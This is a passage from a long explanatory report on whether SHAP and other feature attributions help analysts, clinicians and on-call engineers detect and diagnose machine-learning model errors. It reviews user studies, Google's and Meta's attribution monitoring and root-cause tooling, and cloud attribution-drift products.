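The explanations did make the analysts more confident. They were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone, 27 percent with SHAP and 36 percent with LIME. They rated the available information as high quality for 54 percent of payments with the score alone and 64 percent with SHAP. A team that only asked its analysts for their opinion might conclude that the attributions were working.

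The study had only three analysts, and they saw the SHAP explanations before the other kinds. They may have been slower with SHAP because they had not yet learned to ignore explanations. One analyst also double-checked the explanations. Still, this is the most direct evidence on the bank's situation, and it gives little reason to expect that showing analysts SHAP values would reduce wrong decisions. Analysts were not asked in either study why the model's score was wrong.

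### Clinicians shown biased predictions

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and co-authors tested whether explanations protect people from the errors of a deliberately biased model. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Every clinician saw a standard model's predictions for some patients and a systematically biased model's predictions for others. About half also saw explanations, which were based on the X-ray image and were not SHAP values.

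Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations recovered 2.3 points of that loss (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have had no effect or done some harm, but they may also have prevented more than half of the loss.

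The researchers also concluded that the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the biased models, according to Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research*. Jabbour points out in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. Clinicians are not trained to do this, and the survey by Kaur and colleagues suggests that many data scientists struggle with it too.

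A smaller experiment also found that showing people heat maps alongside a model's predictions had little added benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5 percent when they also saw SmoothGrad heat maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias.

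### When explanations improve decisions

Some studies have found improvements. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), explanations helped clinicians decide more accurately, but the model's advice was correct in every case. Explanations that only made clinicians more willing to follow advice would have produced the same result, and would do harm when the advice was wrong.

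In a 2018 study by Scott Lundberg and co-authors, five anaesthesiologists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen better when they had a model's predictions with SHAP explanations than when they relied on their own judgement. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that none of them saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone may account for the improvement.

The reanalysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) is stronger evidence that explanations can help, because it compares them with the prediction alone. In one experiment, people tried to detect deceptive texts with the help of a model, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In another, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations made little difference. According to the paper, this was because the explanations contained little useful information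 that people did not already have.

This might also explain the results for the fraud analysts, who probably look for many of the same warning signs that the model uses. An on-call engineer, by contrast, often does not know which features produced a score. She can learn this from an attribution, but not whether the device table is correct.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have tested more directly whether people can learn where a model fails. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, deliberately trained an additive model to predict hourly bicycle rentals from too little data, so it made implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. The 42 participants, all with professional experience of decision-making, saw plots of each feature's contribution. Half could ask a chatbot about the plots, and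 the other half could read answers to common questions.

Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and received feedback after each one. They then predicted new cases themselves, with an average error of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. When asked in which range of a feature the model was most wrong, they chose correctly 33 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent expected from guessing. The chatbot made no significant difference.

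These results are encouraging, but the plots may not have caused them. All participants saw the plots and knew that the model was inaccurate, and the feedback showed which predictions were wrong. Common sense about cycling would also have helped. Kruschel and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and plan a larger study that varies the plots, the assistance and the feedback separately. Participants were also tested only on where the model was wrong, not on whether they could discover that the cause was a lack of training data.

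*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a large experiment with image classifiers in which none of the tested attribution methods helped people understand the classifiers' failures. It suggests this is because a heat map shows which parts of an image influence the model's output but not which features the model detects there.

Written explanations are not necessarily better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only a model's prediction were more accurate than the model. The proportion was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation by a language model and lower among those who read explanations designed to persuade. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, and the explanations were not attributions.

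*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) recorded how quickly people decided. Participants' first choices were correct 65.4 percent of the time when they took less than two seconds and 64.6 percent when they took more than twenty. Participants also failed an attention test hidden in the explanations, though the researchers concluded that the test was too well hidden. Because participants chose their own pace, those who decided quickly may have had easier cases, so the timing results do not show how a deadline would affect accuracy.

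*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) used similar examples instead of attributions to explain predictions. People who saw more representative examples took 12.9 seconds per case, while those who saw ordinary nearest neighbours took 15.7 seconds. Both groups found the explanations less helpful when the model was wrong.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence from user studies as mixed, with explanations sometimes reducing overreliance and improving decisions. That description seems right for decisions about individual cases. There is much less evidence on whether explanations help people find model errors, and most of it comes from studies without a suitable comparison group.

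### Testing engineers during an incident

Of these studies, only the one by Kaur and colleagues planted flaws and counted how many people identified them. Okeson and colleagues observed people finding possible faults but did not measure how often they succeeded. Kruschel and colleagues tested whether people could locate errors, but not whether they could identify the cause. The two user studies by Adebayo and colleagues asked people to rate the model, which is closer to measuring trust than the ability to find errors. None of the studies put an engineer in charge of a failing system with an alert, a deadline and incomplete labels.

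A simulated incident could test whether SHAP values help engineers find a fault, without endangering real customers. The researchers would plant a fault in a copy of a working system and give every engineer the usual job logs, release history and input statistics. A random half would also receive SHAP values, after the time they normally take to compute. The delay matters because an engineer may do better by checking the logs during those minutes.

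The main outcomes should be whether the engineer names the broken component and how long she takes. The researchers should also record unnecessary repairs, such as retraining a model when a table has failed, and ask for confidence ratings separately. If 40 percent of engineers find the fault without attributions, a study would need about 95 engineers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase to 60 percent with them. The study would need fewer engineers if each handled several incidents, but few companies employ even that many.

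A third group could receive false attributions, to check whether any benefit comes from the attributions' content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) used this design with clinicians, who unknowingly received shuffled feature contributions in ten cases.

The incidents should include some where nothing is broken and some pairs that have different causes but the same attributions, such as the bank's failed device table and a rush of honest customers with new phones.

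## Reports from systems in operation

Engineers at large companies regularly work with an alert, a deadline and few labels, conditions the user studies left out. Some companies have published accounts of how attributions helped. Most of these accounts come from the people who built the tools, and few compare the results with those of engineers who worked without attributions.

### An alert at Google

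*Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes an incident from October 2019 involving Claudiu Gruia, a software engineer at Google who worked on models that recommend content to billions of people. A monitoring service alerted him that the attribution of one feature, F1, had suddenly fallen. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. Gruia quickly retrained the model. Two other features, F4 and F6, became more important and made up for F1, which restored the model's quality.

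A separate team produced F1. Further investigation showed that an infrastructure migration had greatly reduced the share of cases for which the feature had a value.

The alert gave Gruia the name of a feature and the time of the change. The same fall could have occurred if the meaning of F1 had changed or different users had started to arrive. To learn about the migration, engineers had to look at the systems that produce F1.

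Gruia could restore quality without repairing F1 because F4 and F6 contained similar information. The bank could not fully restore quality without repairing its table of familiar devices. When the table fails and every device looks new, the average log loss rises from 0.41 to 0.99. Retraining the model on correctly labelled payments from that period would lower the loss only to 0.67, because the device feature would be constant and the model could use only the address. Retraining would therefore undo just over half of the damage, while repairing the table would undo all of it.

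Counting missing values would probably also have revealed the problem with F1. Taly and Sato do not say whether such a check was running, or how many other drops in attribution were harmless.

### Waiting for labels

Google's engineers monitor attributions because measuring accuracy, though more direct, requires labels. Taly and Sato write that labels can take days, weeks or months to arrive in fraud detection, credit lending and predicting whether an online advertisement will lead to a sale.

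Some systems receive outcomes much sooner. Meta predicts whether people will respond to advertisements, and attaching outcomes to those predictions takes between several minutes and a few hours, according to *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024). An on-call engineer there can learn that predictions are wrong during the incident, whereas the bank would have to wait for customers' complaints and chargebacks.

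Without labels, the bank could still monitor its average score, which rises from 0.425 to 0.75 when the device table fails. This takes no extra model runs. Attributions would then help the bank decide where to look.

### Errors that leave the attributions unchanged

Taly and Sato give an example in which accuracy collapses and attribution monitoring detects nothing. The true outcome is x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. The model simply outputs x₁. The training data are an equal mix of (1,0) and (0,0), and the live data are an equal mix of (1,1) and (0,1). With the training data as the background, the SHAP values are as follows:

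| Data | Input | True outcome | Model output | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Training | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Live | (1,1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Live | (0,1) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Accuracy falls from 100 percent to zero, but the distribution of SHAP values does not change. The model does not use x₂, so x₂ receives no attribution however much it changes. The model's design is reasonable given its training data, where x₂ was always 0, so the model could not learn its effect.

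A much simpler monitor would catch this fault immediately, because x₂ changed from always 0 to always 1. Loss attribution would also reveal it, but only after the labels arrived. Taly and Sato recommend monitoring the features' distributions as well as their attributions.

They give a false alarm for the same model if the live data consist only of (1,0). The input x₁ has then changed from an even mix to always 1, but the model is still right every time.

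Whether an attribution monitor would detect this change depends on how it summarises the values. Google's product, as Taly and Sato describe it, compares the average absolute attribution of each feature. The SHAP value of x₁ is now always 0.5. Its average has risen from 0 to 0.5, but its average absolute value is still 0.5, so the monitor would not raise an alarm. If attributions were measured from a baseline of x₁ = 0, the average absolute value would double and set off the alarm.

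The same choice can hide a real fault. Here are the bank's values before and after its device table fails, with background data from a normal day:

| Average absolute SHAP value | Normal day | Device table failed |
|---|---|---|
| New device | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Unfamiliar address | 0.075 | 0.1125 |

The average absolute SHAP value of the broken device feature does not change, while that of the working feature rises by half. On a normal day, familiar devices lower the score by as much as new ones raise it, and taking absolute values removes the difference in sign. The device feature's average stays exactly the same because half of the bank's payments normally come from new devices. If only a tenth did, the fault would make that average rise fivefold. An engineer can avoid the problem by also monitoring the average of the signed values.

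### How Meta looks for a corrupted feature

Vishnampet and colleagues at Meta have published the most detailed description of a system for tracing errors to features. The system is used with models that predict whether a person will respond to an advertisement. Hundreds of data pipelines supply the features, some models use the outputs of others, and the models keep learning from new responses.

A corrupted feature can do lasting damage in an advertising system that is retrained on responses to the ads it shows. Suppose the feature makes the model overestimate how often people will respond to some ads. The system then shows those ads more often, and the results enter the training data. The next version of the model learns from displays that would not have happened without the fault. After a while, the features, the labels and the relation between them have all changed, and the original cause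 is harder to find.

The search begins with a calibration alarm. Calibration here is the number of responses that the model predicted in a period divided by the number that occurred, so it should be close to 1. A large deviation may come from a change in users' behaviour, the infrastructure, the model or a feature. Meta's method addresses only the last of these possibilities, in the following steps:

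1. Take a sample of cases from the anomaly and a control sample from before it. The researchers found it best to use the same hour of the previous day, because many features vary with the time of day.
2. Load a version of the model that has not trained on either sample, and run it on separate hardware. A difference between the samples then cannot come from a difference in the model or from a faulty server.
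3. Replace each feature in turn with a fixed default value, and record how much the prediction changes.
4. Combine these changes into one importance score per feature for each sample.
5. Rank the features by how much their importance has changed, and give the top 30 to an expert.

The third step uses feature ablation, not SHAP, and takes one extra model run for each feature in each case. If p is the original prediction and p̃ is the prediction after the feature's value is replaced, the attribution is log(p̃/p) when p is above a fixed threshold and log((1−p̃)/(1−p)) otherwise. This imitates a change in log loss, using the model's own decision in place of the missing label.

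The importance of feature j is then

$$I_j = c_j \cdot \mathrm{median}\bigl(|w_{ij}| : w_{ij} \neq 0\bigr)$$

where w_ij is the attribution of feature j in case i and c_j is the share of cases in which it is not zero. The median limits the influence of extreme cases. Multiplying by c_j reduces the importance of a feature that has lost its values, since a missing value already equals the default and replacing it changes nothing.

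This measure would detect the bank's failed table. Suppose 0 is the default for both features and the threshold is 0.5. On a normal day, half of the payments have a non-zero attribution for the device, with a median size of 1.99, so its importance is 1.00. After the failure, every payment does, and the importance doubles to 1.99. The importance of the address rises only from 0.10 to 0.20, so the device would be first on the list.

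The expert gets the top 30 features, with the change in c_j and the change in rank for each. She then checks where each feature's data come from and what else happened around that time. The researchers say this last step could in principle be automated, but Meta keeps people in charge of it to catch false positives.

With about 1,000 features and 10,000 cases in each of the two samples, the calculation takes about 20 million model runs. Kernel SHAP with 102,400 runs per explanation would need about 100 times as many. The calculation does not need labeled cases, so it can start before the outcomes are available.

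### Eleven corrupted datasets

Vishnampet and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated corruptions of the same data and one case based on a real incident that the team had resolved. They compared ablation with a method that needs no extra model runs and ranks features by how much their correlation with the prediction has changed. The table shows how many of the corrupted features each method ranked in its top 30.

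| Corruption | Features corrupted | Average change in prediction | Found by ablation | Found by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical value doubled | 1 | −0.78% | 1 | 1 |
| Numerical value cubed | 1 | −7.28% | 1 | 0 |
| Category fixed at one wrong value | 1 | 9.27% | 1 | 0 |
| Three random features missing in all cases | 3 | −5.33% | 2 | 1 |
| Three random features missing in half of cases | 3 | −5.23% | 1 | 3 |
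| Two important and two unimportant features missing in all cases | 4 | −8.01% | 2 | 0 |
| The same kind of loss in half of cases | 4 | −6.42% | 2 | 1 |
| Half of the entries in a list removed at random | 1 | 0.12% | 1 | 0 |
| Most recent half of a list removed | 1 | −0.02% | 1 | 0 |
| All weights in a weighted list set to zero | 1 | 0.24% | 1 | 1 |
| Encoded values divided by ten (based on a real incident) | 2 | −8.81% | 2 | not available |

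Ablation found 15 of the 22 corrupted features, a recall of 68 percent. The correlation method has no result for the last case, so its total is 20 features, of which it found 7, or 35 percent. On the ten cases that both methods covered, ablation found 65 percent of the corrupted features.

Ablation found at least one corrupted feature in every case, and the correlation method did so in half of its cases. The researchers included this as a second measure because, in their experience, features that fail at the same time usually have a common cause, so finding one may be enough to lead an expert to the broken pipeline.

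In the last case, the fault made the decoded values of two features about 30,000 times larger. Both features had been unimportant, but during the fault their importance scores rose from 0.0029 to 0.63 and from 0.0082 to 1.18, the two largest changes in the ranking. Meta then changed the model to rescale such values before combining them with others, which makes it less vulnerable to the same corruption.

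These results are good for a list of 30 features. If the model has 1,000 features, a random list of that length would contain any given corrupted feature only 3 percent of the time. But no list from ablation contained more than two corrupted features, so the expert still had to rule out at least 28 sound ones.

The test was also easier than real work in one respect, because every case had a corrupted feature. The researchers did not try the method on anomalies caused by a change in users' behaviour or a server fault, where it should return an empty list. In three cases, predictions changed by less than a quarter of a percent on average, so a calibration alarm probably would not have started the search. The researchers compared the method only with the correlation method, although simple checks on missing values or the range of each feature might have found several of these faults, including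 the values that grew 30,000-fold.

Meta also tried running the method continuously, with an alert raised whenever a feature's importance changed by a large amount. Many of these alerts did not lead to a corrupted feature, though the researchers give no figure for the precision. They explain that in continuous monitoring it is hard to distinguish a corrupted feature from changes in the labels or in the relation between features and outcomes. The result is important because raising an alert when attributions change is the most obvious way to use them in real time.

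The continuous calculation was still useful after another alarm had gone off, because the importance scores were already available and the expert could start with the ranked list instead of waiting for millions of model runs. Vishnampet and colleagues say that this shortens triage, but they do not say by how much.

### Feature isolation in HawkEye

At Meta, this search for features is part of a larger investigation. Meta describes HawkEye, its internal debugging toolkit, as a decision tree that on-call engineers follow from a symptom to its cause.

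An investigation may begin when a measure of a product's success falls. HawkEye first looks for models whose predictions worsened at the same time, because several models and experimental versions may serve the same product. It then checks whether the decline coincided with the release of a new snapshot (a saved version of a model). If a snapshot looks suspicious, the engineer can immediately return to an older one. She still has to find the cause, because an outdated model gradually becomes less accurate.

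HawkEye uses feature attribution when a user asks whether a feature is responsible for a model error. It computes correlations between features and predictions in real time, and runs feature ablation, which is slower but gives stronger evidence. It then shows the user a ranked list of suspect features, if it finds any.

For each suspect feature, HawkEye has a map of the tables and processing jobs that produced it, including changes to their code and settings. The engineer follows this map upstream until she finds where the data first went wrong. At the bank, this step could distinguish the failed device table from a surge of legitimate customers with new phones. Both would produce the same ranked list, but the map would contain a failed job only in the first case.

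Other parts of HawkEye check for faults that do not begin in a feature. One compares the weights of the current snapshot with those of earlier, stable ones and traces extreme values through the network. Another checks the training data for shifts in the labels and lets the engineer pause a pipeline producing bad data. Together, these checks cover most kinds of fault that could explain the bank's blocked payment, but attributions contribute directly to only one of them.

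Meta reports that HawkEye shortened debugging by an order of magnitude over two years, and that finding the responsible features became faster by "several orders of magnitude". In a later account of its advertising systems, Meta reports a 50 percent reduction in the time needed to find the root cause of prediction problems. These numbers may refer to different tasks, and Meta doesn't explain in either account how it measured them. The numbers also cover whole toolkits, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from attributions.

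In the same account, Meta reports large gains from safeguards that do not use feature attributions. It tests each new snapshot on held-out data before putting it into service, and rejects it if it performs badly. The company says this reduced snapshot corruption by 74 percent in two years. Monitors on the features can also keep abnormal values from reaching the models. An engineer with limited time might reasonably set up checks like these first.

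### What monitoring products offer in 2026

Companies without a toolkit like Meta's can buy attribution monitoring from a cloud provider, although the number of options fell in 2026. These products detect attribution drift, a change over time in the typical size of a feature's attributions.

Google added attribution monitoring to its cloud service in September 2021, shortly before publishing the story of F1. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift*, the monitoring job in this first version runs every 24 hours by default and can run as often as once an hour. If the bank's device table failed just after a daily run, the model could therefore score payments wrongly for almost a day before the next check. The documentation also lists common causes of attribution drift, including changes to data sources, changes in users' behaviour and updates to upstream models,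 any of which could trigger an alert.

A second version has a monitoring objective based on SHAP values, but it was still in preview in July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring*. Both versions rely on a separate explanation service, Vertex Explainable AI, which Google Cloud stopped adding features to on March 16, 2026, and plans to shut down a year later. Users who depend on attribution monitoring there will need to find out what will replace it.

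Amazon Web Services (AWS) compares rankings. As AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* explains, its software orders the features by their attributions in the live data and calculates

$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

where f′_i is the feature in place i in the live data, f_i is the feature in place i in the training data, and a is always the feature's attribution in the training data. NDCG stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain, a measure from search engines. It is 1 when the two orders agree, and the software raises an alert when it falls below 0.90.

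AWS gives the example of a college admissions model. In the training data, the attributions are 0.70 for SAT score, 0.50 for grade average and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data, the order is reversed, which lowers the NDCG to 0.69 and triggers an alert. If only SAT score and grade average swapped places, the NDCG would be 0.93 and there would be no alert, even though the feature with the highest attribution had changed.

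This tolerance helps because repeated runs often change the order of features with similar SHAP values. But the measure uses only the order from the live data, so it cannot detect a change that leaves the order intact. The attributions of the SAT score and the other two features could all fall by 90 percent without an alert. The bank's failed device table would not trigger one either, because the device still ranks above the address.

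AWS closed this service, SageMaker Model Monitor, to new customers on July 30, 2026, but existing customers can keep using it. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends a combination of open-source software and other AWS services, which it says covers attribution drift. However, the page doesn't list attribution drift among the things that any of its seven ready-made solutions monitors. They mainly monitor changes in data, model quality, language-model output and computing resources. One uses an identifier for each prediction to match it with a label that arrives later.

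The company also closed SageMaker Clarify, which calculated the attributions, to new customers on the same date. AWS's *Clarify availability change* tells users to install the SHAP library themselves and add attribution drift as another metric in their monitoring. They have to choose the background data, the summary and the alert threshold themselves, and these choices affect which faults they can detect.

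Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* also uses NDCG. In December 2025, Microsoft still listed attribution drift as a preview feature, and it does not recommend preview features for production work. The feature supports only tabular data and requires the original training data for comparison. Microsoft advises customers to combine several signals, such as data drift and attribution drift.

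DataRobot's *Data drift* describes a design that needs less computation. The software calculates each feature's importance once, from the training data, and then plots it against how much the feature's distribution has changed since. An engineer can see which important features have shifted without computing new attributions. The plot would draw attention to the bank's device feature. In the XOR example, it would show that x₂ has changed completely but has no importance, so an engineer who looked only at important features would miss it.

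Product descriptions can make this monitoring seem faster than it is. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2022), a paper by the service's developers, describes it as detecting attribution drift "in real-time", but the service ran as scheduled jobs.

### Why published successes can mislead

Companies have good reasons to publish their successes but few to publish alerts that wasted engineers' time, so a reader cannot work out from these reports how often attribution monitoring helps. The account of F1 appeared on Google's blog with instructions for turning on the new feature in its product, and the teams that built Meta's tools wrote the reports on them. This does not make the reports false, and Vishnampet and colleagues did report that continuous alerts had low precision.

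A company that monitors 1,000 features, each with a 0.1 percent daily chance of a false alarm, would get about 365 false alarms a year. If 12 real faults also occurred and the monitor detected them all, only about 3 percent of its alerts would be correct. The company could still publish 12 accurate reports of those detections without mentioning the false alarms. Missed faults would be even less likely to appear in published reports, because engineers who found them by other means would have no reason to write about attributions.

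Thorough evaluations seem to be rare throughout the field. In an independent review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) examined 94 academic and industry sources on all kinds of monitoring. Of the 78 that presented an approach or tool, 45 did not formally evaluate it, 24 evaluated it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live production. No source covered an entire system, from data pipelines to the decisions based on its predictions. They also found that detecting problems is now largely automatic, while investigating them still takes a lot of human work.

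Some researchers conclude that a team should run several monitors together. *FMMO* (2026) combines attributions with checks on data drift and on the model's confidence, and describes each as inadequate alone. In one of its tests, a detector that examines each feature separately missed a slight drift in age that increased the model's false positives. The combined system raises an alert if any of its methods detects a problem, so it catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. Three independent monitors that each raise a false alarm on 5 percent of days would together raise at least one on about 14 percent of days.

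Independent reports of attribution monitoring failing in a live system are hard to find, so Meta's remark about low precision is the clearest negative evidence. The closures at AWS affect its entire monitoring service, including ordinary data-quality checks, and AWS gives no technical reason for them, so they are not evidence that attribution monitoring failed.
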